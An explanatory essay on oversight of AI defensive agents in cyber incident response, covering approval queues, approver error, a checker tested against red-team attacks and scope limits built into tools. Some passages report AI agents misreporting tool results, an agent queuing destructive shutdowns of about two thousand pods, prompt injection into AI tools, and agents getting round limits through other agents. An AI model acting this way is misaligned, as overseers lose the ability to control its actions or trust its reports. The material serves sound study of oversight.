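# Human-in-the-loop and human-in-command oversight of AI in cyber response, and who answers for delegated decisions

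## What cyber response involves and where a person can stand in it

Cyber incident response is the work of detecting an attack on an organisation's computer systems, stopping it from spreading, removing the attacker and restoring service. Some AI systems now propose steps in this work, such as cutting a machine off the network or revoking a password, and wait for a person to agree, while others take those steps without waiting. The person's role is usually described as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command. These terms come from outside cybersecurity, and writers disagree about what they mean, which becomes a practical problem when an organisation has to write down who may switch off which systems.

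### From alert to recovery

Many organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre, a team of analysts who may be employees or a contractor's staff. The analysts work with events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is much narrower. It is an occurrence that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaches a law or a security policy.

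Far more events occur than anyone could read, so Nelson and colleagues recommend using software to filter them down to a number that people can analyse. Events that pass the filter can raise an alert. An analyst then carries out triage, checking whether an incident has occurred and estimating its severity and urgency. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no team has the resources for that. They recommend ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected machines, how far the attacker has got and how easily the organisation could recover.

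Analysts also have to find out how far the intrusion reaches. They reconstruct what the attacker did and in what order, and look for traces on machines nobody has suspected yet. Nelson and colleagues count this among the hardest parts of a response. A superficial search makes the incident look smaller than it is, and the attacker continues unobserved elsewhere. Automation does not remove the difficulty, since a system can promptly cut off one compromised machine and still miss others.

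Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for example by isolating machines or disabling accounts. Enterprise-wide containment, such as resetting every credential or disconnecting every site, affects most of an organisation at once. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools carry out some containment automatically, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They suggest the same for outside firms, such as an internet provider that might act on its own against a large flood of hostile traffic. But they want incident handlers to be able to choose containment actions by hand, and they note that an organisation's leadership may decide on high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. Most of their automatic examples concern one file or one machine, and authority moves up the organisation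 as the damage from a mistaken action grows.

Fast containment ends the chance to watch the intruder. Some organisations divert an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed environment where analysts can observe what the attacker tries next. Nelson and colleagues advise the response team to talk to the legal department before trying this, since the attacker may use the delay to break into other systems.

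Eradication follows containment. Staff delete the malicious software and close the holes that let the attacker in. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, and may have to replace the hardware if the intruder was very capable. In 2012, when the institute published the previous version of its guidance, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues now say that recovery takes weeks or months in many cases.

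Organisations write down much of their cyber response beforehand in playbooks, which set out the steps for each kind of incident so that the analyst on duty does not have to improvise. Software can run some of these steps, but only as written. A defensive agent is an AI system that can both choose and carry out actions to protect a network. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes "agentic" AI of this general kind as able to take initiative and adapt its approach when circumstances change. Suppose a playbook calls for isolating any laptop that starts encrypting files. Ordinary automation isolates the laptop. An agent might also search the login records, find that the same account had opened a session on a file server, and isolate the server too, although the playbook does not mention it. This freedom makes the agent useful, but it also means that someone has to set limits on what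 the agent may do.

Another response action is a service takedown, which makes an online service unavailable. The service may be the organisation's own, such as a customer portal with a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or it may be infrastructure that an attacker uses, such as the server that sends commands to infected machines. The technical step can look similar in both cases, but different people lose the service and the takedown requires different authority.

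### Two meanings of "escalation"

Analysts commonly say they are escalating an incident when they pass it to someone more senior. Nelson and colleagues distinguish "escalation," which means adding resources or time to a response, from "elevation," which means bringing in a higher level of management. In writing on war and diplomacy, "escalation" means that one side's action leads the other to respond with greater force.

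In cyber response, "the agent escalated" could mean that it asked a manager for permission, or that it disabled a server abroad and provoked a foreign state. From here on, handing up means passing a decision from the agent to a person, or from a person to a superior. Conflict escalation means a response that leads another state or group to answer with greater force. Using separate terms makes it clearer that handing a decision up is often the best protection against conflict escalation.

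### Where the three terms come from

The term "loop" comes from the study of control systems. A thermostat, for example, runs a loop when it measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Later writers added a position "on the loop". By 2012, Human Rights Watch was distinguishing weapons that fire only on a human command from weapons that fire by themselves while an operator watches and can override them.

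The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the European Commission, published the best-known civilian definitions of human oversight in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, which Ó Fathaigh (2019) lists in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under this requirement, the group defined human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", but added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. It defined human-on-the-loop as the ability to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor it in operation. Human-in-command meant the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal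 and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

These definitions are looser than they first appear. The group's wording for human-in-the-loop requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that anyone approve each action. An agent that announced each action and then waited five seconds for an objection would arguably satisfy it, though most people would expect the phrase to mean more. The group's definition of human-on-the-loop also covers design work that may have ended years before an attack.

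The Guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication of the same date, presents all three approaches as possible governance mechanisms. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal.

Human-in-command has a separate and more political origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil-society groups, recommended a "human-in-command" approach in an opinion of 31 May 2017. The official Polish text, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), records 159 votes in favour, 3 against and 14 abstentions. Under this approach, machines would remain machines and people would be able to control them at all times.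 Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in the EESC statement *Artificial Intelligence* that she meant more than technical control. People should also command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks they hand over to it. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that, on another occasion, Muller accepted that a machine might take a decision so long as a human being could explain its reasons. For high risks, she wanted a human being to decide, perhaps with a machine's help.

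The expert group very probably took the phrase from the committee. The EESC (2019) repeated its call for a human-in-command approach in a January position paper, only three months before the Guidelines came out, and in the same paper it asked the group to include particular principles on AI in hiring and the monitoring of staff. Muller also sat on the group, according to her OECD profile, *Catelijne Muller*. This evidence is circumstantial, but the phrase is distinctive.

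### Why the terms conflict

A second meaning of "human-in-command" had already begun to appear in the 2017 opinion. In a passage on the workplace, the committee applied the term to the individual employee, who should keep enough autonomy and control while working alongside an AI system. This is very different from the first meaning, in which a body decides whether society should use the system at all.

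Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023) later went further in that direction in *Human agency and oversight*, a white paper from the Swiss testing company SGS and the research centre Know-Center. They treat human-in-command as another name for "human autonomy", in which a person takes an active part in every decision. Their example is someone using a calculator, and they rate the workload as very high. But they also describe human-in-command as supervising a system's operation and deployment, which is much closer to the expert group's definition, and in their summary they call the category "human-in-control". They concede that the field's terminology is vague and inconsistent.

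Spain's government data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), defines these roles differently. In its account, a human in the loop validates or corrects each proposal before the system acts on it, and a human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself. Those in command set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and can suspend the system, but they need not follow individual cases. A company that promised its insurer "a human in command" of its defensive agent could therefore mean that someone triggers every action, or that the board approved a policy.

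DiNapoli thinks the loop vocabulary can't be fixed, at least for the US Department of Defense. His first complaint is that a person's place in or on the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, is in the loop if the process includes setting the speed and steering, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. Military usage also varies. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, whereas the lawyer James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told a Senate committee in 2020 that in some systems "the human is the loop". Legal scholars have not settled the definition either. Crootof,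 Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes people whom others would place on the loop.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does, so an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as much as one who understands the situation. He adds that it draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. His last objection, which he thinks may be the most fundamental, is that the phrase defines people's place in relation to the machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them. He would replace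 it with "meaningful human control", which he defines as a person keeping the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes.

Much of this is persuasive, but it does not require giving up the terms. DiNapoli allows that loops may usefully describe isolated, well-defined decision cycles, and isolating one machine is close to that. His difficulty over boundaries largely goes away if the loop always means a single action by the agent. The complaint about button-pressing remains, because no definition can make an approver pay attention.

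With the loop fixed in that way, the terms have these meanings in what follows:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. That person is the approver.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- *Human-in-command*: people decide whether, where and within what limits to use the system, and can withdraw its authority. They need not approve each action. Whoever holds this power, a person or a body, is the commander.

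### One laptop, three arrangements

The two loop terms describe where a person stands in relation to an action, while human-in-command describes who has authority over the system that acts. Because they answer different questions, the three terms do not form a single scale from most to least human involvement. An organisation can have both an approver and a commander, or an approver and no effective commander.

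Suppose a clerk's laptop starts encrypting files and contacting an unfamiliar server shortly after two in the morning. The company's defensive agent classifies this as ransomware and decides to isolate the laptop.

If the company keeps a human in the loop, the agent sends its proposal and the evidence to the analyst on duty, and the laptop stays on the network until the analyst approves. The analyst may reject the proposal after noticing that the suspected attack is a backup program the IT department installed that afternoon. If the analyst is busy with another alert, the laptop stays connected. That delay matters because an attacker using AI tools can move from the laptop to other machines within minutes.

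With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop at once and the analyst sees the action on a screen. If the cause was the backup program, the analyst reconnects the machine and the company loses a little time. Because the analyst now judges the action after it happens, they can only repair mistakes.

In the human-in-command version, the head of security, acting as commander, decided weeks earlier that the agent could isolate staff laptops at any hour without asking, and put this in writing along with other limits. Nobody has to approve the isolation or watch it. The commander can read the record in the morning and, if the agent has been cutting off healthy machines, narrow its authority or withdraw it. The analyst who acts as approver in the first version can refuse this isolation and the next one, but can't change the agent's authority and has no say in whether the company runs it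 at all.

Most companies would have reason to mix these arrangements. The same head of security might let the agent isolate laptops by itself, have an analyst watch it during office hours, and require approval before it acts on any server. If the attacker in this example has already used the clerk's password to reach the payroll server, the agent isolates the laptop without approval, then waits for a person to decide what to do about the server.

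## How approval of each action works and when it fails

In the ransomware example, the agent has already cut the clerk's laptop off the network. It needs approval to isolate the payroll server, so it sends a request to the analyst on duty.

### One request from start to finish

A usable approval request includes the exact action, the machine it affects, the evidence, what will stop working and how to reverse it. Here the evidence is a login to the server from the clerk's account, two minutes after the laptop began encrypting files. If the request is approved, nobody can run payroll until someone reconnects the server.

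How much an approval controls depends on how the action is worded. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a structured command names an operation and its arguments. The software receiving it can authenticate the sender, check the command's format and record it. If the analyst approves such a command, the system can run only that command. If they approve a sentence such as "contain the payroll incident", the agent still has to decide what that means, and it may disable every account in the finance department.

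The analyst then has to check whether the agent is right using sources other than its summary, such as the login records on the server itself, a call to the clerk, or the list of planned maintenance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, or give reasons that did not drive their actions. An attacker may also have tampered with the material the agent reads. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers injected malicious prompts, meaning text written to redirect an AI system, into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. An analyst who looks only at the agent's screen is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

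Five minutes is a reasonable allowance for reading the request, checking a record or two and making a phone call. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the agent goes ahead after a time limit, no person has approved the action and the arrangement is no longer human-in-the-loop. An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts. If the intruder moved to a second server while the analyst was on the phone, isolating the first may shut down the company's payroll system without stopping the intruder. The agent should check that the facts still hold before it acts, and ask again if they don't.

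After the agent acts, someone needs to confirm the result. Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the observed state of the system with what the person asked for, not rely on the model's own assessment that it succeeded. In this case, the analyst can check on the network equipment whether the server is still sending traffic.

For each approval, the company should log the request as the analyst saw it, the command, the time, the approver's name, the result and which evidence the analyst opened. Without a record of the evidence opened, nobody can later tell a considered approval from a reflexive one, and recording the approver's name may do little except show whom to blame.

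### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

A five-minute review is tolerable for one server. But if an attack triggers 40 requests an hour and two approvers can each handle 12, the backlog grows by 16 every hour. A request that arrives after the first hour waits 40 minutes before anyone opens it, and one that arrives after two hours waits 80 minutes. To keep up, the two approvers would have to cut each review to three minutes, or the company would need four approvers.

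Requests can still be delayed when there are enough approvers for the average load, because they come in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. At 20 requests an hour and an average of five minutes per review, the same two approvers have spare capacity overall. Yet the average wait is about 11 minutes under the standard queueing model for two servers, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying (exponentially distributed) review times.

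Ranking incidents, as Nelson and colleagues advise, gets urgent requests reviewed sooner but doesn't shrink the backlog. Software has to do much of the ranking before any person has looked at the requests, so a request it ranks too low may wait for hours.

Grouping requests can help more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which a person evaluates related actions together. If the 40 requests came from eight intrusions, five from each, and each group took ten minutes to review, the approvers would need 80 of their combined 120 working minutes each hour. But the reviewer can miss one bad action grouped with four good ones.

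The load on approvers is probably increasing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen this rise since September. The centre said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

### How fast attackers move

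Whether a 40-minute wait matters depends on what an intruder can do in that time. The published figures measure several different things, but people often quote them interchangeably.

CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025 the average was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds, too little time for any approver to check the evidence and stop it. Suppose an agent detects an intruder five minutes after entry. If an approver is free and takes five minutes, the agent acts at minute ten, well before the average breakout. If the request first waits in the 40-minute queue, the agent acts at minute 50, when the average intruder has already reached another machine.

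*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports a still shorter time of 22 seconds. This was the median time in 2025 between a break-in and one criminal group handing its access to another, not the time taken to move between machines. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group now often installing the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Kutscher sensibly advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs of an imminent second intrusion, but doing so would send approvers more requests.

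At the slow end, Mandiant reported a median dwell time, the time intruders remain before they are detected, of 14 days. For espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false pretences, it was 122 days. When an intruder has been present for four months, taking five more minutes to check the evidence will seldom account for much of the harm caused by the delay.

These figures do not isolate what AI contributes. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and says that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, provides more direct evidence on AI attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every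 run they completed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Those hours cover the compromise of a whole hardened network, not the time the model took to reach a second machine, so they aren't comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because it thinks the models can do more than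 the test showed. But the test did not measure how the models would have fared if someone had been cutting off their access along the way. For an approver, the price may matter more than the speed. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can afford many at once, and each detected attempt may add to the approver's queue.

### What it is worth to ask first

Whether the agent should wait depends on more than speed, because isolating a healthy server also does damage. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the loss the company can avoid by acting at once, *M* the loss it can still avoid after the delay, and *C* the cost of the outage the action causes. *L*, *M* and *C* are in the same currency, and doing nothing counts as zero.

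Acting at once is worth *pL* − *C*, since the company pays for the outage whether or not the attack is real. A perfect approver would always discover whether it is real. If *M* exceeds *C*, they would allow the action only when the attack is real, so the company would avoid needless outages but have less left to save. Asking first is then worth *p*(*M* − *C*). If *M* is smaller than *C*, they would refuse even when the attack is real, because the outage would cost more than it saved, and asking is worth nothing.

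Suppose *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 20. For a staff laptop, the outage might cost 2 and the delay might reduce the avoidable loss, *M*, to 8. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 and asking is worth 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3, so the agent should act. For the payroll server, the outage might cost 12 and *M* might be 16. Acting at once is then worth 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2 and asking is worth 0.5 × (16 − 12) = 2, so the company should ask.

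The two examples differ in both *C* and *M*, so it is worth trying the other combinations:

| Outage cost *C* | Still avoidable after the delay *M* | Act at once | Ask a perfect approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | −2 | 2 |

With these numbers, the outage cost determines the better choice for each machine. A shorter delay makes asking more valuable but does not change either choice.

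More generally, as long as *M* exceeds *C*, asking is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *p*(*L* − *M*). The left side is the expected cost of the needless outages the approver prevents, and the right side is the expected damage during the wait. A better detector weakens the case for asking. If *p* rises to 0.9, acting at once is better even for the payroll server, by 6 to 3.6. But this assumes that the company knows *p*. If *p* is the agent's own confidence, and the agent is often confident about backup programs, the company may be relying on the judgement it wanted a person to check.

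### How well people approve

Approvers make mistakes, some of them predictable. In a position paper that reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also describe anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Approvers are vulnerable to both because they usually read the agent's proposal first.

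The same paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. An analyst who no longer investigates ordinary intrusions may struggle to recognise an unusual one. Mitchell and colleagues report that this affects experienced people too. Software developers overseeing coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

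Approval can also fail because of alert fatigue, in which security analysts who receive too many warnings stop examining them. Mitchell and colleagues take one of the measures they propose from research on the same problem among clinicians. The comparison needs care because a tired doctor gets back to work fastest by dismissing the warning, while a tired approver does so by approving the action.

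Anthropic, an AI company, has published an experiment that measured this. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve its actions, and the company wanted to know whether an automatic checker would do better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

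Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's performance stayed about the same. Combining the two would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through.

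Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. An analyst expecting an attack would probably do better, though the experiment cannot show by how much. The decline over a session is more worrying for a security team, because a serious incident is likely to produce a long run of requests.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must be a matter of taste, as there are many ways to organise software, but the rate still suggests that people examine a proposal about the whole task more closely than yet another command.

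Anthropic also regraded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen which mode to work in and a model did the grading.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that people's habits with Claude Code also change with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By around 750 sessions the share was over 40%, as Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared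 with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from human-in-the-loop towards human-on-the-loop. Anthropic interprets the change as a gradual build-up of trust, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but cautions that manual approval was the default setting, so some people may simply have been adjusting the product to suit themselves.

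By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. An analyst on a security team who wrote such a rule would, perhaps without noticing, be setting the agent's authority, which is the commander's job.

### What an imperfect approver does to the calculation

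To include these mistakes in the earlier formula, let *a* be the probability that the approver accepts a request when the attack is real, and *b* the probability that they accept one when it is a false alarm. Asking first is then worth *pa*(*M* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*bC*. A perfect approver has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives the original result.

For the payroll server, the formula comes to 2*a* − 6*b*. If the approver accepts every genuine request (*a* = 1), asking is worth nothing when they also accept a third of the false alarms. If they accept more than two thirds, asking is worth less than −2, and the company would have done better to let the agent act at once. Anthropic's testers accepted 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Accepting false alarms at that rate would make asking worth about −3.2, but this is only an illustration, because a dangerous coding command is not the same as a false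 alarm about a server.

Excessive caution is less harmful in this case. If the approver refused every false alarm and half of the genuine requests, asking would still be worth 1. For the laptop, the same caution would reduce the value of asking from 3 to 1.5, compared with 8 for acting at once.

If the approver accepts everything, asking for approval is worth *pM* − *C*, which is less than the *pL* − *C* from acting at once whenever the delay does any harm. The company suffers the same needless outages as it would without an approver, and gives the attacker extra time.

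### The case for keeping approval, and how to make it work

People sometimes catch what software misses. In one AI Security Institute test, a human reviewer caught harmful code that an agent had produced. An approver may also know things that aren't in any log, such as a noon deadline for running payroll.

Anthropic has made the automatic checker the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In one internal incident, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The checker flagged the commands before they ran, but it can miss dangerous actions. It missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote to get past it, and 7% after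 Anthropic had strengthened it. When one wrong decision can affect two thousand targets, human review takes little effort compared with the damage it could prevent, provided the reviewer examines the action carefully.

Defenders also have more to lose from a careless agent than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One plausible reason is that a defender whose agent crashes a server has to restore the service and explain the outage, while an attacker whose agent does the same may lose a way in. But Chismon also expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up, so requiring approval for every action would also be risky.

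Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to make approval more than a formality. One is to have approvers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, which counters anchoring. If this adds a minute to each review, the two approvers in the queue example can handle 20 requests an hour instead of 24. Another is to plant known errors among the requests and see whether the approver catches them. A missed error can prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. A security team would do better to try this in drills or quiet periods, because during an attack the planted requests would take time from the real ones.

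Managers can also look for signs that approvers have stopped paying attention. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an analyst may stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people know about it. For example, an analyst could leave a request open for five minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the approver's role. These changes are less intrusive than monitoring and address the reasons people approve requests without checking them.

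Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations from the agent would help, but they doubt that explanations would be enough, because people seldom study them closely and a fluent but mistaken one can lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

Sending fewer requests may help more than any of this. In the worked example, acting at once was already the better choice for staff laptops. If 25 of the 40 hourly requests concern laptops and the company stops asking about them, the two approvers have 15 left and could spend seven minutes on each, with time to spare.

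## How command works through limits set in advance

Once the agent no longer needs approval to cut off staff laptops, the commander has to decide which machines count as staff laptops, how many of them the agent may cut off, and what it should do during a software update. The commander does most of this work long before an attack, usually starting from an intention such as "stop ransomware from spreading, but keep payroll running".

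Armed forces pass on intentions of this kind through mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that AI agents can work in the same way. He has tried this as a hobby, with dozens of agents on computers in his basement searching for underpriced AI hardware. Because an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for a post by taking it up, he concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk. Mistakes are less serious in his basement than in a company, where an agent that misunderstood its instructions could stop payroll rather than just buy the wrong graphics card.

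Nichols also gives a good reason not to grant an agent blanket authority. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task rated at 30 hours on all six attempts. Yet it twice failed a task rated at ten seconds that a model from three years earlier had completed. An agent's skill at investigating intrusions is therefore weak evidence of how well it will choose which accounts to disable.

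### From an intention to rules that software can check

For the ransomware intention, the head of security might write these limits:

- Assets: the staff laptops on a named list, but no servers.
- Times: any hour, except while the IT department is making a planned change.
- Data: no laptop that holds trade secrets or sensitive personal data.
- Actions: isolate a laptop or reconnect it, but don't delete files or disable accounts.
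- Number: at most five laptops in one incident.
- Expiry: 31 March, after which a person must approve every isolation until the head of security renews the grant.

Software can check each of these limits against a list, a clock or a counter. For an instruction like "keep payroll running", the company first has to work out which machines payroll depends on. If its records omit the laptop that sends the payment file to the bank, the agent can stop payroll without breaking any of its limits.

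Putting the limits in the agent's instructions does not enforce them, because the agent may misread them or follow text that an attacker has planted. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) advises companies to build the limits into the tools the agent uses. To require approval for deleting emails, for example, a company would remove the agent's permission to delete and have the email system hold each request until a person approves it. Few products can hold one kind of action while letting another run. Where a product can't, Zeltser recommends adding a manual check or, failing that, lowering the agent's authority to a level the company can enforce. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent's own software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls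 for Agentic AI Systems*.

An agent might also get round its limits by asking another agent to act for it. Zeltser's rule is that no agent may use another to do what it is not allowed to do itself. He would also give an agent a separate identity for each kind of work, with only the permissions that work needs. Otherwise the broadest permissions the agent has for any one kind of work apply to everything it does.

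Deciding what the company will sacrifice is more a business question than a technical one. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense, thinks security programmes need a new chain of command and that cyber defence should be an operational problem rather than one for the IT department. The IT department knows which server runs payroll, but the people who run the business should decide whether payroll may stop for a night.

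### Authority as a set of permitted combinations

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, give limits of this kind a mathematical form. They borrow it from the regulation of self-driving cars, where an "operational design domain" sets the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. A company lists its classes of assets (*A*), periods of time (*T*), levels of data sensitivity (*D*) and possible defensive responses (*P*). The agent's authorised scope is a subset of all the combinations:

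scope ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

One combination might be isolating, during normal hours, a staff laptop that holds internal data. The agent may do this by itself only if the scope includes that combination.

Four lists with two entries each give 16 combinations, and the company can authorise any selection of them. For example, it could let the agent isolate laptops at any hour but servers only at night. The company could not set this rule with four separate lists of permitted values, because "server" and "daytime" would each have to be on a list, and the agent could then isolate servers in the daytime too.

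Kang and colleagues nevertheless use separate lists in their worked example of an enterprise, probably because people find them easier to read:

| | Inside the agent's scope | Outside it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Production account roles, customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes | The agent only proposes when information about changes is missing or stale |
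| Data | Public, internal, low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | The company must give explicit authority beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policies across several customers' systems | The deployment loses its due-care status under the framework |

"Production" systems are the ones the business runs on, not test systems. Suppose the agent wants to isolate a test server that holds internal data during an approved quiet period. The action, system, data and timing are all within its scope, so it may go ahead. If the IT department is moving data to that server at the time, the action falls outside the scope. If the server turns out to hold customers' medical records, the agent needs explicit authority granted in advance.

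The example would need fixing before an engineer could turn it into permissions. Its asset row lets the agent revoke sandboxed accounts, but the list of permitted responses doesn't include revocation. The original also labels everything in the middle column "forbidden", although two people can approve some of it.

A fixed scope might leave the agent unable to help in an emergency, so Kang and colleagues add a context condition, Φ, that can let it do more. In their example, the agent may temporarily isolate a production machine if there is both a severe ransomware warning and a fresh attestation, meaning recent evidence that a system is in its expected state. Their formal definition applies Φ only to combinations already in the scope, but the example uses Φ to widen the scope. The condition must depend on things software can observe, such as the severity of the incident.

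The framework also has four control states, which determine how the agent may use its authority:

- Advisory: the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- Reversible automated: the agent acts, provided the company can undo the action within a set time. Quarantining one machine for a few minutes is an example.
- High-impact automated: the agent acts on authority granted beforehand, and a person must review the action afterwards. It might freeze the account that a critical program uses.
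- Halt: the agent stops and keeps only a minimum of authority.

The advisory state is human-in-the-loop. Both automated states depend on a commander and may also have a person on the loop. Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move the agent between states.

### The chance that somebody can step in

A company may say that a person can always overrule its agent without knowing how often this is true. Kang and colleagues make it a quantity to estimate. For control state *s* and time *t*, they define

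*P*(*s*, *t*) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a time limit τ.

Suppose that at three in the morning the override channel works 98% of the time. When it works, a qualified analyst is on duty 95% of the time, and in drills that analyst responds within five minutes in 80% of cases. The probability that an analyst responds within five minutes is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.74. In office hours it might be well over 0.9. Approvals are also slowest at night, so the case for letting the agent act alone is strongest when a person is least likely to be able to stop it.

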